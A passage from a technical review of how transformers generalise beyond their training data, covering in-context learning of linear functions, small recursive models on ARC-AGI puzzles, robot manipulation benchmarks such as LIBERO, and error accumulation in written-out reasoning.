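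Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability. Nothing in the training data indicated that the two families of functions could be added together, as with the pizza sentence in COGS. Even so, the failure rules out a general curve-fitting method, which would at least have fitted the examples in the prompt.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found that transformers can fail to generalise even when every task is a linear function. They trained models on inputs from 10 of 20 dimensions, and the models failed when inputs included the other 10, which least squares can handle. One likely reason is that the weights applied to those directions were never trained. The models did similarly badly when the restriction applied to $w$ instead. The training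 outputs then never depended on the missing directions, so ignoring them would have improved the models' predictions during training.

### How much of the task space training must cover

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the space of linear functions they trained a model on. Each weight vector $w$ had ten entries and a length of one, so each function was a point on a sphere. They trained only on points within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. An angle of 90 degrees covers half the sphere, and 180 degrees covers all of it. They trained 12 models, increasing the angle in steps of 15 degrees, with 50 examples per sequence. They then tested the models on functions from narrow bands of the sphere, all the way to the opposite pole.

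Below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on functions from the part of the sphere they had trained on. From about 120 degrees, they did about equally well everywhere on the sphere. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raised this threshold to about 135 degrees. The threshold was about 120 degrees for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers, and changing the number of dimensions did not move it either.

This is real extrapolation, because with training up to 120 degrees, a test function at 175 degrees is 55 degrees from the nearest training function. Answering with that nearest function would give a squared error of about 0.85, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. However, the untrained region is small in ten dimensions, where a cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere and one of 135 degrees covers more than 99%. The share covered does not seem to determine when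 the switch happens, because the switch also came at about 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%.

Goddard and colleagues also describe partial generalisation from 45 degrees upwards, because these models beat the best method that assumes the function lies in the trained cap. But that method is easy to beat at the far pole. For a 45-degree cap, its error there is about 3.3, which is worse than always answering zero.

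With few examples, specialised models trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees beat least squares on new functions from the same cap, because the cap limited which functions were possible. The general models performed much like least squares but still had a small error after ten examples, when least squares has none.

The number of training functions mattered as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 models on 4 to 2,048 functions each. Models trained on too few functions failed on new ones, even inside the cap of the sphere they were drawn from. Models trained on many functions handled new ones across the whole sphere if the cap was wide, but only within the cap if it was narrow.

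The switch also appeared in other tasks, at about 135 degrees for yes-or-no classification and at about 60 or 135 degrees for small neural networks, depending on how the researchers sampled the networks' weights. When they restricted the inputs instead of the functions, the switch was less clear and came at about 105 degrees.

These results are consistent with the earlier failures. Goddard and colleagues point out that Yadlowsky and colleagues changed the kind of relationship between input and output, while Hill and colleagues tested directions at right angles to everything in training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the second case theoretically in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They prove that a simplified transformer, with one layer of attention and no softmax, can learn any linear function whose $w$ is a weighted sum of the $w$s used in training,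 even in regions where training functions almost never occur. For any other $w$, the error depends on the angle between $w$ and the span of the training $w$s.

The dimensions missing from Hill and colleagues' study lie outside the span, which explains the failure. But even a 15-degree cap spans all ten dimensions, and Goddard and colleagues' models needed a cap of about 120 degrees to generalise. So covering the span does not seem to be enough for ordinary transformers.

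### What carries over to language models

For language models, the most useful result is that the variety and quantity of training data have different effects. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, when the number of training functions was below the threshold, more data from the same functions made the model worse at new ones. Language models train on far more varied material. The threshold also grew slowly with dimension, which suggests that language models may not need examples of every kind of task. It is unknown whether they are above a comparable threshold, because no one can count the tasks in a text corpus or measure the angle between translation and arithmetic. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their experiment with tokens instead of numbers, but the model barely learned.

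Evidence from language models themselves is mixed. Garg and colleagues cite work in which examples helped even when their answers were random, so the model must have recognised the task from something else. They also cite models that learned novel tasks from a prompt. Song and colleagues' arbitrary labels are a clearer test, since a model cannot know in advance that a particular symbol means "plant". But only the labels are new, and the model already knows which objects are plants. Grid puzzles given by example are meant to be a harder test, in which the rule is new too.

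*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) scores a model by how much better it predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than by its performance on particular tasks. This measures how much the model gains from the extra context, but the model could gain just as much by recognising a familiar kind of document as by learning something new from it.

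## Learning from small datasets

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on 32 million linear functions, and it learned to fit new ones. When examples are scarce, the outcome depends more on the network's inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into it. Transformers have fewer such assumptions than the networks they replaced, so they usually have to learn the rest from data.

### Assumptions in the network or in the data

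A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, is designed on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Each output depends on a small square of pixels, such as 3 by 3, and the same nine weights apply at every position. A layer that linked every pixel of a 32-by-32 image to every output would have about a million weights. A filter that has learned to detect an edge in one corner detects it in the others without further examples.

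A recurrent network has a similar assumption about time built in. It updates its state with the same function at every step, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. To track whether a string has had an even number of 1s so far, the network only has to learn four cases of $f$ (two states, each with two possible bits). A transformer can compute the answer from all earlier tokens at once, so nothing in its design favours learning a step that it can repeat.

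The vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each one as a token. It uses the same weights for every patch but has to learn which patches are neighbours. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2020, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size after training on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. It outperformed them only after pretraining on far larger datasets, the largest with about 300 million images.

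Better training methods soon narrowed the gap. Touvron and colleagues at Facebook reached competitive accuracy with ImageNet alone by using a convolutional network as a teacher and much heavier augmentation. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples. A network that sees the same cat shifted, flipped and cropped learns that position doesn't matter, even though its architecture doesn't assume this.

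### Counting the examples needed to track a state

*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many examples transformers and recurrent networks need to learn the same task. The model adds a sequence of numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by $m$. For $m = 5$ and the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the remainders after each number are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0, so the answer is 0. With $m = 2$, the task is parity.

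They compared a six-layer transformer with two single-layer recurrent networks, an LSTM (a 1997 design) and a dense state-space model, in which each input selects a matrix that multiplies the state. For each setting they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, and the whole search took more than 200,000 runs. The test sequences had the same range of lengths as the training sequences, so the models did not have to extrapolate.

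These are the numbers of training strings needed for parity on strings of 2 to 20 bits:

| What the model writes | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| All running totals, after reading the input | 744 | 13,400 | not learned |
| The running total at each input token | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |

Two strings can be enough because a long string with a running total at every bit usually contains all four cases of the update. But that figure understates the data used, because the researchers decided which run had succeeded by testing on up to 2,000 more strings, which someone with only two strings could not do.

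The transformer failed in the first row even though its training set could include nearly all of the 2.1 million possible strings. But every run ended after 250,000 steps, so a transformer that would have grokked the task later counts as a failure.

The best format depends on the architecture. The transformer usually does best with an ordinary chain of thought. A recurrent network that writes the running totals after the input must first recall the whole input from a fixed-size state, so it is limited more by its memory than by its ability to track the total.

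The transformer also shared little of what it learned between lengths. For addition with $m = 5$ and a chain of thought, it needed about 30 examples to learn sequences of exactly ten numbers, but 1,100 to learn all lengths from two to ten together. Ebrahimi and colleagues define a sharing factor

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

where $N_n$ is the number of examples needed for length $n$ alone and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the number needed for all lengths up to $L$ at once. A model that reuses one procedure has a factor well above 1, since each length helps with the others. The transformer's factor here was 0.28, so separate models for each length would have needed less data in total than a single model for all of them. In the other two formats its factor was about 1 or lower. The recurrent networks had factors well above 1, except when they wrote the totals after the input.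 Results were similar for tracking rearrangements of five objects.

At twice the longest training length, the transformer never scored above 0.04 in any setting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The recurrent networks scored 1.00 in most settings when they wrote a total at each token, but they also failed when they wrote the totals after the input. This test puts the transformer at a disadvantage, because it follows GPT-2 and so would have had untrained position vectors beyond the training length. Those vectors cannot explain the sample counts, though, because those tests stayed within the trained lengths. Kraus and colleagues' transformers, using a different chain of thought, did generalise to twice the training length on parity.

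### Does one set of biases suit language and arithmetic?

A stronger bias towards repeated steps would help with running totals but might make a model worse at other tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined this trade-off in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* by letting data shape part of the architecture. They replaced two fixed functions in a transformer, the softmax in attention and the curve that each feed-forward neuron applies to its input, with adjustable curves made of straight segments. The new attention has the same form as linear attention.

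They first trained several models that shared the same curves, tuning the curves on data not used to train the weights. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch, on the same task or a different one. If curves tuned for one task help with another, the two tasks benefit from similar biases.

The gains were large on simple algorithmic tasks. Models learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast, and results varied less between random seeds. For copying, the researchers started from a transformer with ALiBi, trained its weights on strings of up to 10 symbols and tuned its curves on strings of up to 15. New models with these curves copied strings of 16 to 20 symbols better than ordinary ALiBi models, though not perfectly. Some of this improvement came from tuning the curves on strings longer than 10 symbols.

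Few of these gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones such as addition with normal and reversed digits. Many of the tuned architectures did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for. On English text and computer code, tuning brought only small improvements, but these carried over much better between datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that standard transformers suit natural language better than code and are poorly suited to algorithmic tasks.

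Each architecture was tuned for one dataset at a time, so these results don't prove that language and arithmetic need incompatible biases. A single set of curves may help with both. The researchers suggest tuning for several tasks at once as a next step.

### Small networks on grid puzzles

Some very small networks do surprisingly well on little data. Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a new rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained a Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) with 7 million parameters from scratch. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 44.6% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

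TRM holds the input, a draft answer and a working state. A two-layer network updates the working state six times and then revises the draft. Three rounds of this make one step, and the model takes up to 16 steps. Training compares the draft with the correct answer after every step.

The design also learned hard Sudoku from 1,000 puzzles, each reshuffled in 1,000 ways that keep the rules intact, and solved 87.4% of 423,000 test puzzles. That version had no attention, so it was not a transformer. A version with attention solved 74.7%. On mazes, the version with attention scored 85.3% and the one without it scored zero. As in Teney and colleagues' experiments, an architecture that suited one task failed on another. A network with four layers and fewer updates scored 79.5% on Sudoku, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to overfitting on scarce data.

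TRM simplified the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), and several groups have since improved on both. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) introduces VARC, which treats each grid as an image and trains an ordinary vision transformer on ARC data alone. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) stabilises the repeated updates. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHARM. The table gives scores on the public evaluation puzzles. The parameter counts exclude the puzzle labels described below.

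| System | Parameters | Generated examples | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | no | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7M | no | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 13.6M | no | 59.5 | 11.7 |
| VARC | 73M | yes | 60.4 | 11.1 |
| CHARM | 14M | yes | 84.0 | 46.7 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two of the groups retrained URM, another recursive model, and reported scores of 53.3% and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-1. That 8.5-point gap is larger than Shakhvalieva and colleagues' lead of about six points over URM.

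Progress extends beyond ARC-AGI. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports a gain of 7.6 points over TRM on six kinds of pencil puzzle, after training on 9,305 puzzles.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tested a clear change of distribution. Their models filled in the missing operators of an arithmetic expression so that it gave a stated result. The models trained on results up to 101, and the harder test used results from 102 to 201. The final model scored 71.2% on the harder test, compared with 36.2% for the best earlier recursive model. Its score is probably somewhat high, because it is the best of eight settings on that same test. Another version, which differed only in how far training signals travelled back through the repeated updates, scored 99.6% on results in the training range and 17.9% on the harder test.

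### How the puzzle solvers train and answer

Most of these systems see the evaluation puzzles' own examples during training. For HRM, TRM and their recursive successors, the procedure works as follows:

1. Every example pair from an evaluation puzzle joins the training set as a separate input and answer. The answer to the test grid stays out.
2. A program makes up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating or reflecting the grids and swapping colours. Each variant gets its own label, which is a learned vector.
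3. After training, the model receives the test grid and a label, but no examples. It has to apply the rule that it learned to associate with that label.
4. The model answers many variants of the test grid. The program reverses the rotations and colour swaps, and the most common answers become the final attempts.

The model therefore learns each puzzle's rule by changing its weights, not by in-context learning.

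### What the ablations credit

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, gave a trained TRM the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. We would expect this even from a model that had learned every rule, because the label is its only information about which rule to apply, so the result does not show that the model had memorised answers.

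The labels do change what "7 million parameters" means. Zhao and colleagues count about 876,000 labels of 512 numbers each for ARC-AGI-1, or 448 million learned parameters in addition to the network. Most of that is redundant. For puzzle $i$ with rotation or reflection $g$ and colour swap $\pi$, CHARM builds the label from shared parts:

$$e = (1 + \gamma_{g,\pi}) \odot p_i + \beta_{g,\pi} + U r_{i,g,\pi}$$

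Here $p_i$ is one vector per puzzle, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ adjust it entry by entry in the same way for every puzzle. Only $r$, a list of 32 numbers that the matrix $U$ expands to 512, is specific to the variant, so the network no longer had to learn that a rotated puzzle is the same puzzle. This design cut the label parameters to a fifteenth and raised accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 from 60.0% to 62.7% without generated data.

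*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found that 300 augmented variants per puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000, and that 30 came within 4% of the maximum performance.

Examples with new grids helped more than rotated and recoloured ones. Programs that implement the rules of the training puzzles can generate as many new examples as needed. With ordinary labels, these examples raised Zhao and colleagues' score from 60.0% to 78.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 15.4% to 28.2% on ARC-AGI-2. CHARM started from random weights, but some of its training data came from these programs. People wrote the programs for ARC-AGI-1, and a coding agent running GPT-5.4 wrote those for ARC-AGI-2, so the ARC-AGI-2 examples draw on the knowledge of a large pretrained model.

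In Roye-Azar and colleagues' test, TRM scored 38.3% after its first recursion step, and further steps added only about two points. Repetition seems to matter more during training. ARC Prize found that HRM's score doubled as the number of refinement steps rose from one to eight, and that training with 16 steps instead of one improved the model's first answer by more than 15 points. A plain transformer with the same refinement steps came within about 5 points of HRM's score.

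Recursion is not necessary to reach TRM's score on ARC-AGI-1. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an eight-layer transformer without recursion that reached 44% after an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Removing the puzzle labels lowered its accuracy to 24%, as did using one coordinate instead of three in its position encoding. The position encoding gives the transformer information about where cells lie on the grid, which a convolutional network has from the start. Recursion makes a much larger difference on Sudoku. With the full training set, Shakhvalieva and colleagues' recursive model solved 98.4% of puzzles, compared with 18.3% for a model without recursion.

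Roye-Azar and colleagues' TRM scored 29.3% with a single answer to the original grid and 40% with a vote across its answers to 1,000 variants of that grid. ARC Prize found that variants mattered more in HRM's training than in its voting.

### What a score means after training on the test puzzles

Training on the examples of test puzzles does not leak the answers, and ARC Prize accepts the practice. The benchmark tests learning a rule from a few examples, which these systems do. But their scores reflect the whole training procedure, because a finished HRM or TRM cannot attempt a new puzzle until it has trained on that puzzle's examples and learned a label for it. The model page *arc tiny transformer models* reports that a transformer with 50 million parameters scored 9% as trained, and 47.8% after further training on the test puzzles' examples and choosing among 128 candidate answers.

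Much of the performance comes from the test puzzles' own examples. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on those examples, without the 560 other puzzles, it still solved 31%, compared with 41% in the original report. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, which trains a network of 76,000 parameters on one puzzle at a time and solves 20%. The eight-layer transformer dropped to the same score when it was trained on each puzzle separately. Training on hundreds of test puzzles together therefore helps considerably, and a solver given the puzzles one at a time would not have that advantage.

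The skill extends to puzzles the developers have not seen. HRM scored 32% on ARC Prize's hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the drop from its public score was larger than usual but not severe. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, started from a TRM that had trained on public puzzles and scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set. After 12,500 more training steps on the examples of hidden puzzles, it solved 6.7% of them. In an earlier trial on public puzzles, training only new labels and keeping the rest of the network fixed gave a score near zero.

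CHARM's shared labels make that kind of learning more effective. Zhao and colleagues took a version trained on ARC-AGI-1, froze the network and learned one vector of 512 numbers for each new puzzle. It solved 39.7% of 233 unseen training puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and 10.8% of 114 evaluation puzzles. With separate labels for every variant, the figures were 19.7% and 4.5%. The frozen network must therefore contain operations that it can apply to some new rules.

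Its ability to recombine what it has learned is much weaker. In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 1,500 rules for updating a grid, showing it each rule for only one number of steps (1, 2, 4 or 8). They then tested it on the same rules with the other numbers of steps. It got none right with separate labels and 3.7% right with labels built only from shared parts.

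## Robot manipulation outside the training conditions

The small-data problem is harder in robotics, because a person usually has to steer a robot arm through a task to record each demonstration. Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox noted early on, in *Perceiver-Actor* (2022), that transformers do well with large datasets but data for robotic manipulation are limited and expensive. They compensated with a stronger inductive bias, giving their transformer the scene as a grid of small cubes and having it pick the cube the gripper should move to next. It learned 18 simulated tasks from a few demonstrations of each. Most later systems rely on pretraining with images and text instead.

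### From camera images to arm movements

A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model, a transformer pretrained on images and text. Further training on demonstrations turns it into a robot controller. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from the company Physical Intelligence:

1. Camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables" become one sequence of tokens.
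2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes the sequence.
3. A smaller transformer, the action expert, attends to the results and produces the next 50 movement commands. On most of the company's robots, that is one second of movement.
4. The robot executes 15 or 25 of the commands, and the model then plans again from new images.

Demonstrators do the same task in different ways. If one passes a mug on the left and another on the right, the average of the two movements hits the mug. The action expert therefore learns to turn random noise into one complete movement. Training mixes a recorded movement $a$ with noise $x_0$,

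$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau a, \qquad 0 < \tau < 1$$

and teaches the network to predict the direction $a - x_0$ from the mixture. In use, the network starts from pure noise and follows its own predicted direction in a few steps (five in π0.7).

### Near-perfect scores on LIBERO

The usual test for robot manipulation models is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores above 98% for the best models. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to see. A model could therefore score almost perfectly by memorising one movement per task.

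In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing one of seven conditions at a time. The table shows the average success rate of all ten and the individual rates of two, in percent.

| What changed | Average of ten | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 28.5 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 30.5 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
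| Image noise or blur | 50.8 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 60.9 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 61.0 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Instruction wording | 65.3 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background textures | 67.5 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

Several models that had scored about 95% fell below 30% when the camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell less because it also has a camera on the wrist, which moves with the gripper. A version without the wrist camera scored 16.8% from the new viewpoint. Adding objects to the table lowered several models' scores only a little, but moving the target object lowered them much more.

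Rewording the instruction lowered success less than most other changes, and Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were not using it. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction. When the instruction named the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task. In LIBERO's training data, each instruction comes with a nearly fixed layout, so the picture is often enough to identify the task. As with the pizza sentence in COGS, the data fit more than one rule. However, π0's success fell 33 points when the instruction was reworded, which would not happen if it ignored the words, so Fei and colleagues go too far in concluding that models tend to ignore instructions completely.

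### LIBERO-PRO and the wrong instruction

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording, the task itself or the surroundings. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, reproduce its leaderboard and add their own model. Averaged over four sets of ten tasks, the success rates in percent are:

| Model | Appearance | Wording | Surroundings | Positions | Task |
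|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93 | 97 | 68 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 91 | 91 | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 53 | 21 | 1 |
| RageVLA | 72 | 93 | 86 | 59 | 52 |

The position test swaps the positions of objects. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. The arm made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. They also report that one model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when a single instruction combined the two tasks.

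The zeros in the last column are less reliable than they look. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's code takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which stays the same when the task changes. Common evaluation programs therefore give the model the old instruction but check for the new goal, so a model that did as told would fail. Zhou and colleagues' own formula for this test also changes the goal and keeps the instruction. In an independent rerun of π0.5, giving the model the correct instruction raised the task score from 4% to 26%. Nobody has established which instruction each leaderboard entry received.

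This fault does not explain the position results, because the instruction stays correct when objects trade places. In the same rerun, π0.5 scored 27% on the position tests, close to the leaderboard's 21%. But π0.5 seems to correct its aim within a limited range rather than only repeat a memorised movement. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by set distances along one side of the table, and π0.5 succeeded in 91% of trials at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 11% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. A fixed movement would probably miss a small object that had been moved 7 cm. Another fault in the benchmark's files put the object beyond the arm's reach in half the tasks at 35 cm.

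### Training on rearranged scenes

RageVLA comes from Singh and Kanjilal's company, Ragento, and shows how much the training data matter. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases, such as approaching or grasping an object, and moved each phase along with its object. If $T_o$ is the object's original pose, $\tilde T_o$ its new one and $T_e$ the gripper's pose in the demonstration, the new gripper pose is

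$$\tilde{T}_e = \tilde{T}_o\, T_o^{-1}\, T_e$$

The product $T_o^{-1} T_e$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object. A grasp 3 cm above a bowl's rim therefore stays 3 cm above it wherever the bowl is. The simulator replayed every new movement, and Singh and Kanjilal kept the 132,610 that completed the task.

Their model also receives a list of the objects and their positions from a separate vision network. To check that the model used the list, they gave each object another object's position in it and left the camera images unchanged. The success rate in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%.

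RageVLA, with 0.21 billion parameters, averaged 72% on LIBERO-PRO, while π0.5, with 3.3 billion, averaged 53%. A version of RageVLA with a larger action network reached only 73%. The advantage was uneven, and RageVLA did worse when objects changed colour or texture, which its training data never varied. On changed tasks with correct instructions, its lead came from two of the four task sets, and π0.5 was slightly ahead on the other two. Singh and Kanjilal did not test the new data and the object list separately, so either could account for most of the gain. The vision network recognises only LIBERO's objects, and it was trained on simulator labels that are not available in a real kitchen.

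Singh and Kanjilal describe another approach, ASPIRE, a harness in which a language model writes and debugs a control program for each task. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE came close to full success when positions and tasks were changed. On one set of tasks, the two best language models took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

### π0.7 and the meaning of "unseen"

Physical Intelligence took the opposite approach to RageVLA and used more data of every kind. Its π0.7 model, which appeared in April 2026, learned from recordings of many kinds of robot, including failed attempts, as well as videos of people and material from the web. Labels for speed, quality and mistakes keep the bad recordings from degrading what the model learns from the good ones, and when the model is used, the prompt specifies fast, top-quality work without mistakes. On laundry folding, models trained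 with these labels improved as Ai and colleagues added poorer demonstrations, while models trained without the labels could get worse.

Success rates often exceed 90% on tasks from the training data, but are between 60% and 80% on unseen tasks, or on familiar tasks using a robot with no training data for them. In the clearest test, the model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time. Operators of the smaller training robots often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, so it was not copying the recorded movements.

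π0.7 also followed instructions that contradicted its training data, such as putting the dishes in the trash and the trash in the dish bin. To move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had practised, it depended on a picture of the next goal from a separate image generator. Long new tasks needed more help. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from one instruction, but it could load the fryer when a person talked it through the steps. A second model trained on those spoken steps then replaced the person with little loss.

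Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure which tasks are "seen" or "unseen". They did not set out to collect data for the new tasks, but the dataset may contain related skills under another label or as part of another task. They write that the model may mostly be "remixing" what it knows, which they argue is the essence of compositional generalisation. That fits the usual meaning of the term, provided the combination is new. If someone in the dataset already loads a similar fryer, the model may be recalling the skill. This may not matter to a user, but it makes the result a weaker guide to how the model will handle the next appliance. The shirt test is stronger evidence because the company knows that this pairing of task and robot was missing from the data.

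Removing the 20% of the robot data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. This agrees with the image experiments of Uselis and colleagues. But π0 and π0.5 showed no consistent gain when Wilcox and colleagues added 736 tasks that used familiar actions on different objects, with ten demonstrations each.

### Putting known skills in sequence

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which combinations training has to cover. A simulated arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. A small transformer was trained on four tasks that together included every object, container and button once. Its success rate on the other combinations was 0.4%.

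After further training with a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, the model succeeded on 54.7% of the combinations missing from the first stage. It had by then seen each combination once, so this figure does not measure performance on unseen combinations. A new model trained on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. Wang and colleagues infer that, before this further training, the first model could grasp, place and press but could not select the right skills for an unfamiliar instruction.

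Choosing the training tasks better avoids most of the problem. Suppose the objects, containers and buttons are each numbered from 0 to 3, and the button for each task is the remainder when object plus container is divided by 4. This gives 16 tasks in which every pair (object and container, object and button, container and button) occurs exactly once. A model trained on 16 tasks with this property had a 78.2% success rate on the 48 unseen tasks, about the same as the 78.6% average of a model trained on all 64.

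Giving the model only the current step also helped when the steps were independent, but it failed when they depended on each other. In another task, two objects had to go into different containers, and the instruction did not say which container the first object should go in. A model that received one step at a time could not know which container to keep free for the second object. These networks learned to act from scratch, so the results may not carry over to pretrained models such as π0.7.

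### Recovering from a failed attempt

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well, so a missed grasp can leave the robot in a situation it never trained on. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected 2,178 such situations from the failures of six models on LIBERO tasks and had models continue from there. They sorted them by the repair required. OpenVLA-OFT, which completes 97% of ordinary LIBERO tasks, recovered at these average rates over four task sets:

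| Repair required | Success |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same action | 48% |
| Adjust the action to a small change | 26% |
| Restore the object first, such as a bowl knocked out of place | 14% |
| Clear an obstacle that was not part of the task | 5% |

Recovery rates fell as the number of commands the robot executed before looking again rose from 4 to 32. Giving the model the first image of the task helped a little, probably because it shows how the scene should look.

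Training on human demonstrations of recovery raised OpenVLA-OFT's average from 23.0% to 25.4%. (Liu and colleagues give the starting average as 20.8%, but their four scores average 23.0%.) Its score on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 97.1% to 96.6%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that recovery skills do not transfer to a model's own mistakes in normal use. But OpenVLA-OFT had only about three points left to gain on those tasks, so the test could hardly have shown such a transfer. GR00T N1.5, an NVIDIA model, had more room to improve but rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%.

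### Perception, language, control and attention

A success rate does not separate a robot that misunderstood its task from one that dropped the right object. Wilcox and colleagues therefore put several possible tasks in every scene and recorded when the robot completed the wrong one. With $S$ for the rate of correct tasks and $D$ for the rate of wrong ones, they report $S/(S+D)$. Their figures for π0.5 on single-arm tasks imply roughly this breakdown, in percent:

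| Test | Right task | Wrong task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 63 | 9 | 28 |
| New positions | 69 | 13 | 19 |
| New examples of known objects | 55 | 17 | 28 |
| New combinations of steps | 47 | 11 | 43 |
| New kinds of object | 26 | 33 | 40 |

With new kinds of object, π0.5 completed the wrong task more often than the right one. When it did the wrong task, the arm worked but the model had matched the words to the wrong thing, which is a failure of both language and perception. With new combinations, most failures ended with neither the right nor the wrong task done. This suggests a problem with controlling the arm, although a model that had misunderstood the instruction could also stop halfway.

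Wilcox and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol, a general OpenAI model, control two simulated arms through a harness without any robot training. It succeeded on 41% of familiar tasks and 52% of those with new kinds of object, while π0.5's success rate fell from 69% to 19%. GPT-6.1 Sol could identify the objects but was poor at passing them between hands (27% success) and at tasks with hinged or sliding parts (13%).

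Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models by disturbing their inputs or their commands to the robot. The models kept on average 54% of their normal success when the robot's sense of its own position was wrong or missing, 55% with disturbed images, 56% with disturbed instructions and 61% with disturbed commands. This ranking means little, because there is no common scale for comparing the severity of a blurred image with that of a late command. The individual tests are more useful. Delaying commands by five steps left every model with less than half its normal success. Adding one irrelevant clause to an intact instruction left five models with 60% or more of their normal success, but reduced the other two almost to zero. One of those two was OpenVLA-OFT, which therefore does respond to its instruction, though badly.

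None of these experiments isolates the effect of attention. Dilution is an unlikely cause of the failures because it requires the input to get longer. An extra object changes the content of the image tokens but not their number, and π0.7 compresses its past frames into as many tokens as a single frame. Attention may still contribute to the camera failures. When a fixed camera always shows the soup in the same part of the image, a head can learn to attend to that location instead of to the soup. This is not inevitable with attention, since RageVLA's action network also uses it and follows objects to new places when given their positions.

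## Written-out reasoning on harder and unfamiliar problems

When a language model writes out its reasoning, an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too, because they build on it. Writing out the steps still helps a great deal, because it gives the model more passes through its layers and a place to keep intermediate results.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly errors add up. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to bring the whole stack to the third peg. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance of a perfect solution is

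$$P = p^{\,2^n-1}$$

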